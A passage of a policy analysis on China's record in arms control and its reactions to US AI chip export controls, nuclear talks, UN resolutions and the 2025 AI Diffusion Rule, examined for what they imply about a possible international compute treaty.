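China has been less willing to accept limits on the number of its weapons. In 2020 the Trump administration pressed China to join talks on a successor to New START, the treaty that then capped American and Russian deployed strategic warheads at 1,550 each. China refused. Fu Cong, the head of arms control at its foreign ministry, said that July that China would gladly take part if the United States reduced its arsenal to China's level, but that he knew this would not happen. The American military stockpile of nuclear warheads was then about twelve times the size of China's.

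The white paper states this refusal as a general rule. It says that countries with the largest arsenals have "special and primary responsibilities" and should make "drastic and substantive reductions" that are verifiable, irreversible and legally binding. It also says that all nuclear-weapon states should join the negotiations "when conditions are ripe", but the government gives no number at which they would be.

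The order makes military sense because a proportional cut can threaten the weaker side's ability to retaliate while leaving the stronger side's intact. If one country has 3,800 warheads and another has 320, and both cut by half, the first still has 1,900. The second has 160, and it could lose some of those in a surprise attack and more to missile defenses.

But a condition with no number lets China put off its own limits for as long as it likes, and its arsenal has been growing. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that China had about 600 warheads at the start of 2025, roughly a sixth of the American military stockpile. The ratio of American to Chinese warheads had halved in five years with hardly any American reduction, while Beijing's stated terms stayed the same. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The Chinese white paper on arms control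 in the "new era"*, the white paper was the government's first statement of nuclear policy since the expansion became public. It still describes the force as the minimum that national security requires. That minimum can rise without any change in official policy because it depends on what the other side builds, including Golden Dome, the American missile defense project that the white paper objects to.

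China's votes on disarmament do not always match its stated principles either. It says it has favored the complete prohibition of nuclear weapons since the day it acquired them. Yet in October 2026, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026), it was one of seven countries to vote against a Japanese-led resolution seeking to abolish nuclear weapons, which 150 countries supported. The United States abstained. China's poor relations with Japan may have influenced its vote as much as the resolution's wording did.

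Epoch AI estimates that about seven times as much AI compute is located in the United States as in China, which is close to the nuclear ratio of about six to one. If Fu's terms were applied literally to compute, the United States would have to give up about 86 percent of its computing power before China joined in.

In a milder version, the United States would make partial cuts while China kept building, and talks on a joint limit would follow. In the earlier example, A would go from 100 units to 60 and B would be free to grow from 20. Unlike the equal ceiling of 60, this arrangement would not stop B from growing past 60. American negotiators would surely want China's ceiling in writing before the United States cut anything.

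A cap on the size of training runs might satisfy the Chinese rule without requiring the United States to scrap any chips. If negotiators set the cap above the largest run that a Chinese company could manage, it would at first bind only American companies, and Beijing could present that as the leader going first.

China lived with a much smaller nuclear arsenal for decades because a modest number of warheads that can survive an attack may be enough to deter one. There is no obvious amount of compute that is enough, since companies compete for customers and a larger computer usually produces a better model or serves more people. Even with warheads, China chose the low number itself, could revise it, and never promised another country that it would stay behind.

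### The suspension of July 2024

American and Chinese officials met on 6 November 2023 to discuss nuclear arms control, their first formal dialogue on the subject in almost five years according to The Spokesman-Review's *China suspends nuclear talks with the U.S. over Taiwan arms sales*. On 17 July 2024 China said it would not hold another round for the time being. DW's *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales* (2024) quotes China's foreign ministry as saying repeated American arms sales to Taiwan had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere" and that responsibility lay fully with the United States.

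In 2024, China halted nuclear arms control talks with the United States and openly gave American arms sales to Taiwan as its reason. The sales had no bearing on whether the talks would make either country safer, so the decision is direct evidence that American conduct in one dispute can stop Chinese cooperation in another. Analysts cited in Reuters' *China says it has halted arms control talks with US over Taiwan* (2024) saw the halt as a potentially serious setback, since Russia was also refusing to discuss nuclear restraint with Washington.

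It is less clear how much Beijing gave up by halting the talks. *China says halted nuclear arms talks with US*, a news report from the same week, notes that a White House official had urged Beijing in January to respond to "some of our more substantive ideas on risk reduction". The two sides had announced no further dialogue between then and the halt. The United States had also been selling arms to Taiwan for decades before the November meeting. Beijing may have been using the sales to justify leaving talks it did not much value, or it may have hoped to punish Washington for the sales by withholding talks that Washington wanted, and the timing fits both explanations.

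Although China suspended the consultations, its spokesman, Lin Jian, offered continued communication on the basis of "mutual respect, peaceful coexistence and win-win cooperation", according to Asia News Network's *Beijing suspends arms control consultations with US* (2024). Four months later, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, would decide on any use of nuclear weapons. The suspension therefore did not prevent a narrow agreement, though one that required neither country to give up weapons or admit inspectors.

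Talks about compute would be more exposed to this kind of linkage because chip exports are clearly related to a treaty on chips, whereas an American official could argue that Taiwan and nuclear risk are separate subjects. Any long negotiation would also have to continue through several rounds of arms sales to Taiwan, where most of the advanced chips are made.

### The white paper on AI and export controls

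China published its third white paper on arms control in November 2025, after those of 1995 and 2005. The section on AI is short and concerns military uses. In it, China says that humans should keep control of weapons systems and bear final responsibility for them, and that major countries in particular should be "prudent and responsible". It also says that it "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race". The paper does not propose limits on chips, computing power or the size of training runs, and does not mention pausing the development of frontier models.

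Beijing writes more sharply about access to technology, accusing "a handful of countries" of cutting supply chains and restricting what developing countries can do with science "in the name of nonproliferation". In the section on military AI, it opposes stretching the idea of national security and calls for eliminating "deliberately created sci-tech barriers". It also rejects "discriminatory and exclusive rules" that blocs of countries write and then use as an excuse to sanction others.

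This is close to the hegemonic reading, except that the government objects specifically to rules that some countries impose on others. It could not consistently object to all restrictions on trade in dangerous technology, because China belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their controls on nuclear exports, and the white paper presents China's own export control law as an achievement. A compute limit that China had helped to write would therefore avoid the main objection, though Beijing could still say that it hindered development.

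China also complains that "a certain country" withdrew from the treaties on anti-ballistic missiles and intermediate-range missiles. It means the United States, which left the first in 2002 and the second in 2019, when it accused Russia of cheating. A weaker party has a practical reason to worry about withdrawal, because the side with more chip factories would pull ahead fastest if a compute treaty ended.

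In the white paper, China says that nuclear transparency should be voluntary and suited to each country's circumstances, and that openness about intentions and policies has "the most practical significance". Statements of intent would be of little use to a compute treaty, which would need counts of chips. In *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, Rust (2025) thinks that detailed transparency about the arsenal was never likely.

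China's record under the Chemical Weapons Convention is different. By the end of 2024 it had received 701 on-site inspections, 508 of them at civilian industrial sites, which by its own account is more than any other member. The total partly reflects the size of China's chemical industry, but it also shows that China will let foreign inspectors into commercial plants on a large scale when every member has the same obligations and the inspectors work for an international body. AI data centers are mostly commercial sites too. Counting the chips in them might be no more intrusive than inspecting a chemical plant, but finding out what the chips were computing would be more intrusive.

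### The peaceful-uses resolutions

In 2021 China took its complaint about export restrictions to the United Nations in a draft resolution. It was China's first arms-control proposal there in 30 years, according to *UN General Assembly panel adopts China's draft arms-control resolution* (Zhang, 2021). The draft's 27 sponsors included Russia, Pakistan, Cuba and many African states (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2021). The General Assembly adopted later versions in 2022, 2024 and 2026.

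The UN General Assembly resolution *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2024) affirms that all states have an "inalienable right" to exchange equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes. It notes with concern "undue and increasing restrictions on exports", especially to developing countries, and calls for agreements on proliferation that are multilaterally negotiated, universal and non-discriminatory. Its main request is only that governments not maintain restrictions incompatible with their existing obligations. The resolution is not binding, and a government that thinks its export controls are lawful can ignore it.

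| Vote | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly, December 2021 | 78 | 53 | 32 |
| First Committee, November 2024, paragraph on export restrictions only | 87 | 53 | 22 |
| General Assembly, December 2024 | 105 | 53 | 24 |

The white paper describes the 2022 and 2024 votes as overwhelming. In 2024, the resolution passed by about two to one, or with 58 percent of the vote counting abstentions. In 2021, it had passed with less than half of the vote by the latter measure. Opposition, mostly from the United States and its allies, did not shrink between 2021 and 2024. According to UN General Assembly records, the 27 additional votes in favor came from a net drop of eight abstentions and 19 absences. China had mobilized countries that were undecided or not paying attention, but had not won over its opponents.

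The committee's separate vote is more useful here because it covers only the sentence about export restrictions. The UN General Assembly committee report records 87 votes to keep that sentence, so support held up well even on the most contentious point, with fewer delegations voting than in the later plenary. A government that called a compute treaty discriminatory would find many governments willing to listen.

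The 2024 resolution does not mention AI. By the fourth adoption, on 4 December 2026 Beijing time, the foreign ministry had linked the resolution to AI. *外交部：促进科技和平利用与国际合作是人心所向* (万 and 曹, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, quotes the spokesman Guo Jiakun on the rapid development of AI and the widening gap between rich and poor countries. He then condemned the abuse of export controls and the building of a "technological iron curtain". He said the resolution had passed by a high vote but gave no count.

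These principles could also embarrass China. The text says that the right to peaceful uses "should not be abused for proliferation purposes", so it allows for a universal limit on dangerous AI. It is much harder to reconcile with a deal between the United States and China that gives every other country a small quota. China has asked the Assembly four times to condemn that sort of arrangement.

### Arms control as "struggle"

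McGuire also says Chinese military strategists believe that Soviet concessions in arms talks weakened the Soviet Union and contributed to its decline. An officer who believed this would see an American offer of mutual limits as a trap, even if the terms were generous.

McGuire worked on arms control with Russia at the State Department and has presumably read much of this literature. But he names no Chinese author, book or date, so readers cannot tell whether the view is standard doctrine or the opinion of a few officers. The word "struggle" is also weaker evidence than it looks in English, because the Chinese term, *douzheng*, is ordinary Communist Party vocabulary that officials use for diplomacy and the campaign against corruption. The English version of the white paper avoids the word, which proves little because the government wrote that version for foreigners.

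The underlying idea is also not unique to China. Jaswant Singh made much the same argument about the test ban, and Kato Kanji made it about battleships. The idea is sometimes right, but for a compute treaty it matters most whether people who hold it reject every limit or only those that look like bad deals.

Alastair Iain Johnston, a political scientist at Harvard, has studied that question most closely. In a 1996 article, he judged that most of the change in Chinese arms control policy until then was tactical adaptation, with little change of belief. His book *Social States* (2008) gives more weight to social pressure. He argues that the test-ban treaty put real constraints on China's weapons program, and that China signed without being bribed or threatened because its leaders cared about its standing as a responsible power and did not want to be isolated from the developing countries that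 supported the ban. If he is right, a compute limit with wide support in Africa, Asia and Latin America would put more pressure on Beijing than the same limit backed only by Washington.

McGuire also calls China's record of compliance poor, and some evidence from the 1990s supports him. In 1993 the United States imposed sanctions over Chinese missile transfers to Pakistan, after Beijing had promised to observe international guidelines on missile exports. The inspections of chemical plants and the halt in announced nuclear tests are evidence against his view. China seems to have kept formal treaties with equal rules better than informal promises made under pressure from Washington, though there are few cases to judge from.

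Evan Medeiros, who later advised President Obama on Asia, examined those export promises in *Reluctant Restraint* (2007). He found that American pressure and inducements both did much to change Chinese behavior, and that Chinese officials gradually came to accept some of the norms. In 1997, for example, China agreed to end new nuclear cooperation with Iran, and the United States then put into effect a long-delayed agreement that allowed American companies to sell reactors to China. McGuire's "maximum pressure" approach omits such inducements.

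He attributes Chinese distrust to the lack of any Chinese experience like the Cuban Missile Crisis, which frightened Washington and Moscow into the agreements of 1963. But China did have a nuclear crisis in 1969, when its leaders feared a Soviet nuclear strike after fighting on the border and left Beijing. Kennedy and Khrushchev could each destroy much of the other's country, while China in 1969 had few weapons to retaliate with. Its leaders had good reason to conclude that they needed a stronger deterrent before they could safely discuss limits.

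Tong Zhao, a Chinese nuclear specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, sees a similar belief behind the recent nuclear build-up. He argues that Chinese leaders expect a larger arsenal to make Washington accept China as a power it must live with, and that this political aim matters more than any particular military plan. McGuire expects a widening American lead in AI to make Beijing negotiate, but Zhao's account of the nuclear case suggests that Beijing would first respond by building faster.

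## US chip export controls and China's response

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted which AI chips its companies may sell to China. China never agreed to these export controls, so its reaction is only indirect evidence of how it would treat a negotiated limit, but that evidence now covers four years of statements and actions. In late 2025, the United States relaxed one of the controls, and China had to decide how many of the affected chips it wanted.

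### The rules of 2022 to 2024

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the first rule on 7 October 2022. It required American companies to get a license, which officials would normally refuse, before selling China any chip that met two thresholds. The first was a processing score of at least 4,800, which is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The second was the ability to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, which matters for large training runs. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training, met both thresholds, with a score of 4,992 and a data exchange rate of exactly 600 gigabytes per second. The rule also restricted equipment for making advanced chips and covered chips made in other countries with American technology.

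The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) justified the controls on the grounds that the chips were used for weapons of mass destruction, military modernization and human rights abuses. Yet the thresholds applied to every buyer in China, so sales to a shopping website required a license, as did sales to a weapons laboratory.

The next day, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning accused the United States of abusing export controls to "maintain its sci-tech hegemony" (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on October 8, 2022*). On 13 October a reporter asked her about the American aim of "maintaining an enduring competitive edge over the PRC", and she answered that the Cold War "zero-sum mentality" was neither popular nor constructive, according to the ministry's transcript for that day (2022). A day later she promised to oppose "bullying practices in sci-tech",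 according to China Daily's *China to work with intl community to oppose protectionism* (2022).

The Chinese state press was the first to describe the US export rule as containment. China Daily, citing officials and experts, called it part of a systematic push to "contain China's rise in technology". In March 2023, President Xi Jinping accused Western countries, led by the United States, of "containment, encirclement and suppression". He was speaking about relations in general, but the word carries more weight coming from him than from a newspaper.

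Nvidia soon got around the 2022 thresholds by selling China the A800 and H800, which processed data as fast as the A100 and H100 but exchanged it with other chips more slowly. In October 2023 the Commerce Department therefore dropped the data-exchange test. The new rule controlled any chip with a performance score of at least 4,800, and any chip scoring at least 1,600 that packed that performance into a small enough area. Exporters of somewhat weaker chips had to at least notify the government, starting at a score of 2,400 for most designs.

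In December 2024, the US revised the controls again, restricting high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory that AI chips need) and more chipmaking equipment, and blacklisting 140 more companies. China's commerce ministry called each revision "unilateral bullying".

In 2022, American officials admitted that their controls would lose effect over time unless other countries joined in, DW reported. Japan and the Netherlands, which make much of the world's chipmaking equipment, adopted similar restrictions in 2023. Chinese officials could then complain about a bloc of countries as well as about the United States.

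### The H20 and Huawei's Ascend chips

Nvidia designed its H20 to fit under the 2023 thresholds. Its score of 2,368 is about a seventh of the H100's, but it reads from memory faster, which makes it good at running trained models. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it would need a license to export the H20 or any chip that matched its memory or data-exchange speed. In July the administration said it would grant the licenses, and in August it agreed to do so in return for 15 percent of Nvidia's and AMD's revenue from AI chips in China.

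In *Divergence without divorce* (2025), Chen Dingding, a professor in Guangzhou, and Chen Yingfan called this payment "heavily biased toward revenue rather than risk mitigation". They published the essay through a think tank run by China Daily, which has an interest in making American policy look bad. But many American critics agreed with them on this point, since a chip that is too dangerous to sell does not become safe when the government takes a share of the price.

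In May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated American export controls. It argued that the rules cover foreign chips made with American technology, and that Huawei had probably had these chips made without the required license. By that argument, a Chinese company could be breaking American law by using Ascend chips in a data center in China.

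The department soon softened the text to a warning about the risks of using advanced Chinese chips, including some Ascend models. But on 19 May, according to the Brazilian magazine IstoÉ, China's commerce ministry said that the discriminatory measures remained, that they broke the understanding reached at trade talks in Geneva, and that Washington was interfering even with Chinese companies' use of Chinese chips at home. It called this a typical act of unilateral bullying.

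The hardest of China's complaints to dismiss is that the controls reach chips made and used in China. Governments often refuse to sell rivals advanced technology, but few claim authority over what a rival makes and uses on its own territory. This complaint also bears most on a compute treaty, because a national cap would have to count Huawei's chips as well as Nvidia's. By agreeing to a cap, China would accept a restriction much like the one it denounced in May 2025. Its consent would remove the legal objection, but perhaps not the suspicion that the United States wants to limit China's own industry.

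### Permission to sell the H200

In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 scores about 15,800, more than three times the 2023 threshold and nearly seven times the H20's score. Under a January 2026 rule, officials consider applications case by case for chips that score below 21,000 and have a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify for this review, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips do not. China's foreign ministry responded mildly to the December announcement, with a stock phrase about mutual benefit through cooperation.

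Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the main conditions on these shipments. A seller may ship at most half as many chips to China as it ships to US customers. An independent US laboratory must test the chips, which then incur a 25 percent tariff, and Chinese buyers must screen their own customers.

According to a congressional summary reported in Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026), the Commerce Department showed Nvidia its proposed export conditions, and Nvidia collected edits from Alibaba and ByteDance and passed on their views. Nobody has established whether the department accepted any of the edits. Even so, Chinese companies were able to comment on an American export control before it took effect, so the line between imposed and negotiated limits is less sharp than official statements suggest.

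The milder tone ended in November 2026, when Washington restricted overseas data centers that rent American chips to Chinese companies. The foreign ministry called this "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures in a statement printed in Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Neither statement, as reported, contains the word "hegemony". The word "containment" appears in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*, but it comes from a professor in Shanghai.

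The change from "hegemony" to "coercion" probably means little. Xi was about to meet Trump, so the ministries had a reason to show restraint. The foreign ministry also still accused Washington of "unjustifiably suppressing" Chinese high-tech industries, which is much the same charge.

### Retaliation with minerals

CSIS's *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War* judged China's response in the first few months after the October 2022 export controls to be far from equivalent to the American measures. In 2023, China opened a security review of Micron, an American memory chip maker, and then barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying its products. China also began to require export licenses for gallium and germanium, two metals used in semiconductors.

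In December 2024, a day after the United States revised its chip export controls, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. This ban had more force because China produces 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, according to American government estimates cited in *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (The Straits Times, 2026). In April 2025, China began requiring licenses to export seven rare earths (metals used in magnets, motors and weapons), this time in response to Trump's tariffs.

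China's measures of October 2025 went furthest. It announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export many products containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, and that it would review uses in advanced chips case by case. The United States has long claimed the same kind of authority over foreign goods made with American technology. Beijing condemns that practice as "long-arm jurisdiction," and its officials presumably understood that they were adopting it.

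Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of that month. China then suspended the October measures and the ban on the three metals for a year, and Washington suspended a rule that had extended its blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies. The Straits Times credits the Chinese controls with helping to make Washington back down. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) describes a tacit understanding since then, in which the United States holds off on new technology restrictions and China keeps exporting the minerals. American officials complain that rare-earth magnets have arrived more slowly than they expected.

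After the new American rule, China could have ended this arrangement in November 2026 by letting the suspensions expire. Despite its talk of countermeasures, it had kept the truce as of early December but shortened its term to two months, extending the suspensions until 10 January 2027 for the rare-earth measures and 27 January for the ban on the three metals. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that China's general licensing requirements remain in force, as does its ban on exports to American military users.

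China's minerals give it more leverage over a compute agreement than one would expect from its share of the world's chips. If the United States broke its promises, China could restrict materials that American chipmakers and arms manufacturers need. But this leverage will weaken as other countries open mines and refineries, so China may prefer to bargain sooner.

### The chips waiting in Hong Kong

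China was already pushing to make its own chips well before the 2022 controls, which made that effort more urgent. It set up a national investment fund for semiconductors in 2014. CSIS considers April 2018 the decisive moment for China's leaders. That month, the United States cut off supplies to ZTE, a Chinese telecoms manufacturer that depended on American parts, and the company nearly collapsed.

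In autumn 2025 Beijing issued guidance that new data centers with any state funding should use only Chinese AI chips, according to a Reuters report discussed on Sinica. Most data centers in China take some state money. Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove installed foreign chips or cancel their orders for them. Because Huawei's systems use more electricity than Nvidia's for the same work, local governments also cut the power bills of some large data centers by up to half. Andrew Polk of the consultancy Trivium China points out that the guidance was never a published regulation, which leaves Beijing free to relax it.

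The H200 was a harder test because Washington was now offering a chip better than anything made in China. The United States approved the sale of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* cites licensing data showing that Tencent alone had permission to buy 150,000. But in July, Li's *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026) reported that deliveries were still negligible.

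Beijing admitted a first batch of Nvidia H200 chips in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each buyer had to keep most of its US allowance, thought to be as many as 100,000 chips, outside mainland China. By November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. About 600,000 more H200s sat in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports, according to unnamed sources in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. An H200 performs as many operations per second as an H100, so the chips in Hong Kong had about two-thirds of the computing power that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in all of 2026.

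Chinese companies wanted the chips. On the unofficial market, the price of a server with eight H200s roughly tripled in a year, to more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000). ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered over 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that American rules allow. The Chinese government was reluctant to let companies buy the chips, and it was willing to hurt its own leading AI companies by restricting them.

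The details suggest that the government was trying to protect demand for Chinese chips. In July officials reportedly told companies that they could buy a limited number of H200s for training models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, but should prefer Chinese processors for running them. Chinese chips are weakest at training, while running models is a larger and steadier market that could keep Chinese chipmakers in business. The requirement to keep most of the American chips abroad also fits this policy, because it let companies use them without making data centers in China depend on them.

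Distrust of the supplier must also have played a part. The US government had allowed exports of the H20 to China, stopped them and allowed them again within about three months, and Chinese regulators had questioned Nvidia over possible security flaws in the chip. In November 2026, Nvidia stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China without giving a reason, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter. A Chinese data center built around the H200 would have had no dependable supplier by then.

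Alternatively, Beijing may have been holding out for better chips. Nvidia had sought permission to sell China its Blackwell chips, and buying every H200 would have weakened the case for offering more. But bargaining can't easily explain the data-center guidance, which Beijing kept in place after Trump approved the H200. Beijing had no obvious reason to damage its own companies' projects to improve its bargaining position.

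On this evidence, China values access to American chips but will give up much of it for independence. That weakens one of the obvious incentives the US could offer in a compute treaty. An offer of more H200s would probably win few concessions, because Beijing has already declined to import most of those available. Chipmaking equipment or high-bandwidth memory would be worth more to China, since either would help it make its own chips, but these are the items Washington least wants to sell. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) cites Secretary of State Marco Rubio's testimony in June that the equipment controls were crucial to keeping the American technological edge.

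### What Washington says it wants

American officials have repeatedly denied trying to contain China. Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen said in April 2023 that the administration had not designed its national security measures to win an economic advantage or stifle China's modernization. In Hanoi that September, President Biden said he did not want to contain China. Jake Sullivan, his national security adviser, said the chip controls were narrowly tailored and not a technology blockade.

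But three weeks before the 2022 rule, Sullivan had also said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough. In technologies such as advanced chips, he said, the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible". He did not limit this to weapons. The American law firm ArentFox Schiff read the rule the same way. In *US Drops New Export Controls* (2022), it told clients that the rule would probably damage the Chinese chip and supercomputer industries and that this was "clearly the point". This was the firm's opinion, but it was advising exporters and had no reason to help Beijing.

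The controls also have a real military purpose, which partly explains their breadth, since an exporter has little control over a chip after the sale. According to Khaleej Times, Reuters reported that a Chinese university with deep ties to the People's Liberation Army had bought H200 chips in October 2026 despite being on an American blacklist. If US officials cannot stop military users from buying chips inside China, they have a reason to restrict sales to the whole country. To Beijing, however, a rule written for this reason looks the same as one meant to hold back Chinese AI in general.

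The Trump administration's arguments for selling chips also appeal to American primacy. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, said that H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that the aim of selling the H20 was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long argued that sales keep China dependent while bans strengthen its chipmakers. He has billions of dollars at stake, but Beijing seems to share his analysis, since it has limited imports to avoid that dependence.

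The Chinese view is therefore right about an important part of American policy. Officials under both presidents have openly said they want to preserve an American lead, and have disagreed mainly over whether to do it by withholding chips or by selling older ones. The stronger charge, that Washington wants to stop China's technological development altogether, is less well supported by the record. The thresholds do not cover ordinary chips for phones, cars and computers. Washington has several times approved sales that a total ban would have blocked, and its November 2026 rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media.

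### Effects on Chinese AI

The controls have held down the amount of compute in China, though the exact effect is unknown. Nvidia said in late 2023 that China and other restricted destinations had been generating 20 to 25 percent of its data-center revenue. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned only about 5 percent of the world's AI compute by the end of 2025. The comparison is rough because one figure measures sales and the other ownership, but the downward direction is clear.

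For several years the thresholds mainly changed which chips China bought. CSIS projected that China would have 4.6 million AI processors at the end of 2025, including about 2.7 million that Nvidia had modified for the Chinese market, such as the H800 and H20, and 1.9 million from Huawei. The controls on equipment and memory probably have a more lasting effect, since Huawei still depends on foreign memory.

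Chinese companies have also obtained compute by renting overseas data centers and using smuggled chips. Before the November 2026 rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that rented overseas data centers would provide nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, and smuggling another 7 percent. According to one lawmaker in WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026), Huang acknowledged to Congress in December that some American AI chips had been diverted to China. He did not specifically say that they were Nvidia's.

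The United States' large lead in chips has so far given it a fairly short lead in AI capabilities. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. This doesn't prove the export controls failed, because Chinese companies might have drawn level without them, and a shortage of compute also limits how many customers a company can serve.

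Investors seem to have expected the November rule to hurt Chinese AI developers and help Chinese chipmakers. The day after the rule, shares in the developers Minimax and Z.AI fell by more than 6 percent, while shares in Semiconductor Manufacturing International, China's leading chip foundry, rose by as much as 9 percent. However, one day's trading is weak evidence, and investors can be wrong.

Since 2025, the effect of American controls has become harder to separate from that of Chinese policy, which has caused some of China's present compute shortage. Based on Epoch AI's estimates, the 600,000 H200 chips in Hong Kong would have added roughly 30 percent to the compute China had at the end of 2025 if Beijing had admitted them.

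## Chip quotas and licences for third countries

Chinese companies can get around American export controls through other countries. A company that cannot import a chip may be able to get one from a middleman in Singapore or rent one in a Malaysian data center. The US government has twice responded with rules for these third countries. The first, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, limited how many chips most of the world could import, and is the closest any government has come to a worldwide quota on computing power. China objected to it, and so did allies and neutral states, though often for different reasons.

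### Three groups of countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the rule on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. It required a license to export advanced AI chips to any country, with different terms for three groups of countries, as Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* explains. Eighteen allies and partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could go on buying freely. China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo were effectively barred from buying the chips. All other countries formed a middle group whose purchases were capped.

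BIS set the cap in total processing performance (TPP), the score it already used in its controls on China. Each middle-group country could import 790 million TPP in all from 2025 through 2027. An Nvidia H100 scores 15,824, so the cap came to about 50,000 of them. One American company, xAI, had put 100,000 at a single site in Memphis in 2024. A middle-group country could also get chips in other ways:

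| Route | Allowance | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cap, 2025–2027 | 790 million TPP | 50,000 |
| Cap after a security agreement with Washington | Up to double | 100,000 |
| Small orders outside the cap, per buyer per year | 26.9 million TPP | 1,700 |
| Approved operator, per country, by the end of 2027 | 5,064 million TPP | 320,000 |
| Approved operator from the United States or another top-group country | 7 percent of the operator's own AI compute in any one country | Varies |

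The larger allowances required cloud companies to give BIS a plan for limiting Chinese equipment in their data centers, and required approved American operators to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States. A middle-group country could therefore host far more than 50,000 chips, but only through operators that the US government had vetted.

Rhodium Group infers that the rule was meant to keep the training of frontier models in the United States and a few trusted countries, to tie the rest of the world to American AI infrastructure before China could offer an alternative, and to shut China out. BIS stressed security, but the rule went beyond stopping smuggling by keeping half of American operators' compute in the United States. Rhodium's interpretation is close to the charge of hegemony.

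### Complaints about rank and complaints about quantity

A government that objects to its rank will protest even against a cap it would never reach, while one that objects to the quantity may not mind being in the middle group if it gets more chips.

The European Commission objected mostly to how the rule ranked EU members, with ten in the top group and seventeen in the middle one. On the day the rule was released, Commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič said they were concerned, and that the EU should be able to buy American chips without limits because it was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk. They did not ask for a higher cap. The split also posed a practical problem, since goods move freely between EU members.

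Poland's digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, also criticized the decision. Poland spent a larger share of its economy on defense than any other NATO member and hosted about 10,000 American troops, yet it ranked below Ireland, which isn't in NATO. No announced Polish project came near the cap of 50,000 advanced chips. The Swiss government also raised its exclusion with Washington, and it was in a similar position. Its national supercomputer, Alps, has 10,752 Nvidia processors, about a fifth of the cap, and was running before chips would have started to count toward it.

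The number of chips allowed mattered much more to the Gulf states. In May 2025, Reuters reported a preliminary agreement under which the United Arab Emirates (UAE) could import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. Each year's imports could therefore be ten times the ordinary cap for three years. Malaysia also had reason to worry about the limit, because the number of data centers in its southern state of Johor was growing quickly and many of them served foreign customers.

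India had both complaints. The government's AI program announced about 18,700 processors in January 2025, well under the cap, but the conglomerate Reliance was planning a gigawatt-scale data center at Jamnagar that would need several hundred thousand. An Indian semiconductor industry association expected little effect at first and delays to the largest data centers later. The cap was also the same for every middle-group country, so it allowed India one H100 for every 29,000 people and Malta one for every 11. Large countries can therefore see a uniform cap as very unequal, and any treaty that set national quotas would meet the same objection.

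China's commerce ministry condemned the rule as an abuse of export controls that also obstructed other countries' normal trade. The rule mostly continued an existing ban on China, so China's practical complaint was that Washington was restricting the places where Chinese companies could still buy or rent chips. That February, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned that customers in the middle group would turn to China if they could not count on American supply. Microsoft had a commercial interest because it wanted to build data centers in those countries, but BIS shared its concern, which is why it tried to tie them to American suppliers early.

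### The withdrawal

Exporters would have had to comply with most of the rule from 15 May 2025, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. On 13 May, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The American agency repeated the complaint about rank, saying that the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status".

Complaints about rank are easy to settle, since the United States can move Poland to another list without giving up any chips. Washington handled complaints about quantity by bargaining with one country at a time. On the day BIS dropped the rule, Nvidia announced a first sale to Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company. Two days later, the UAE and the United States announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, and the UAE promised to invest in American data centers at least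 as large. The licenses came slowly. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorized Humain and the Emirati company G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each.

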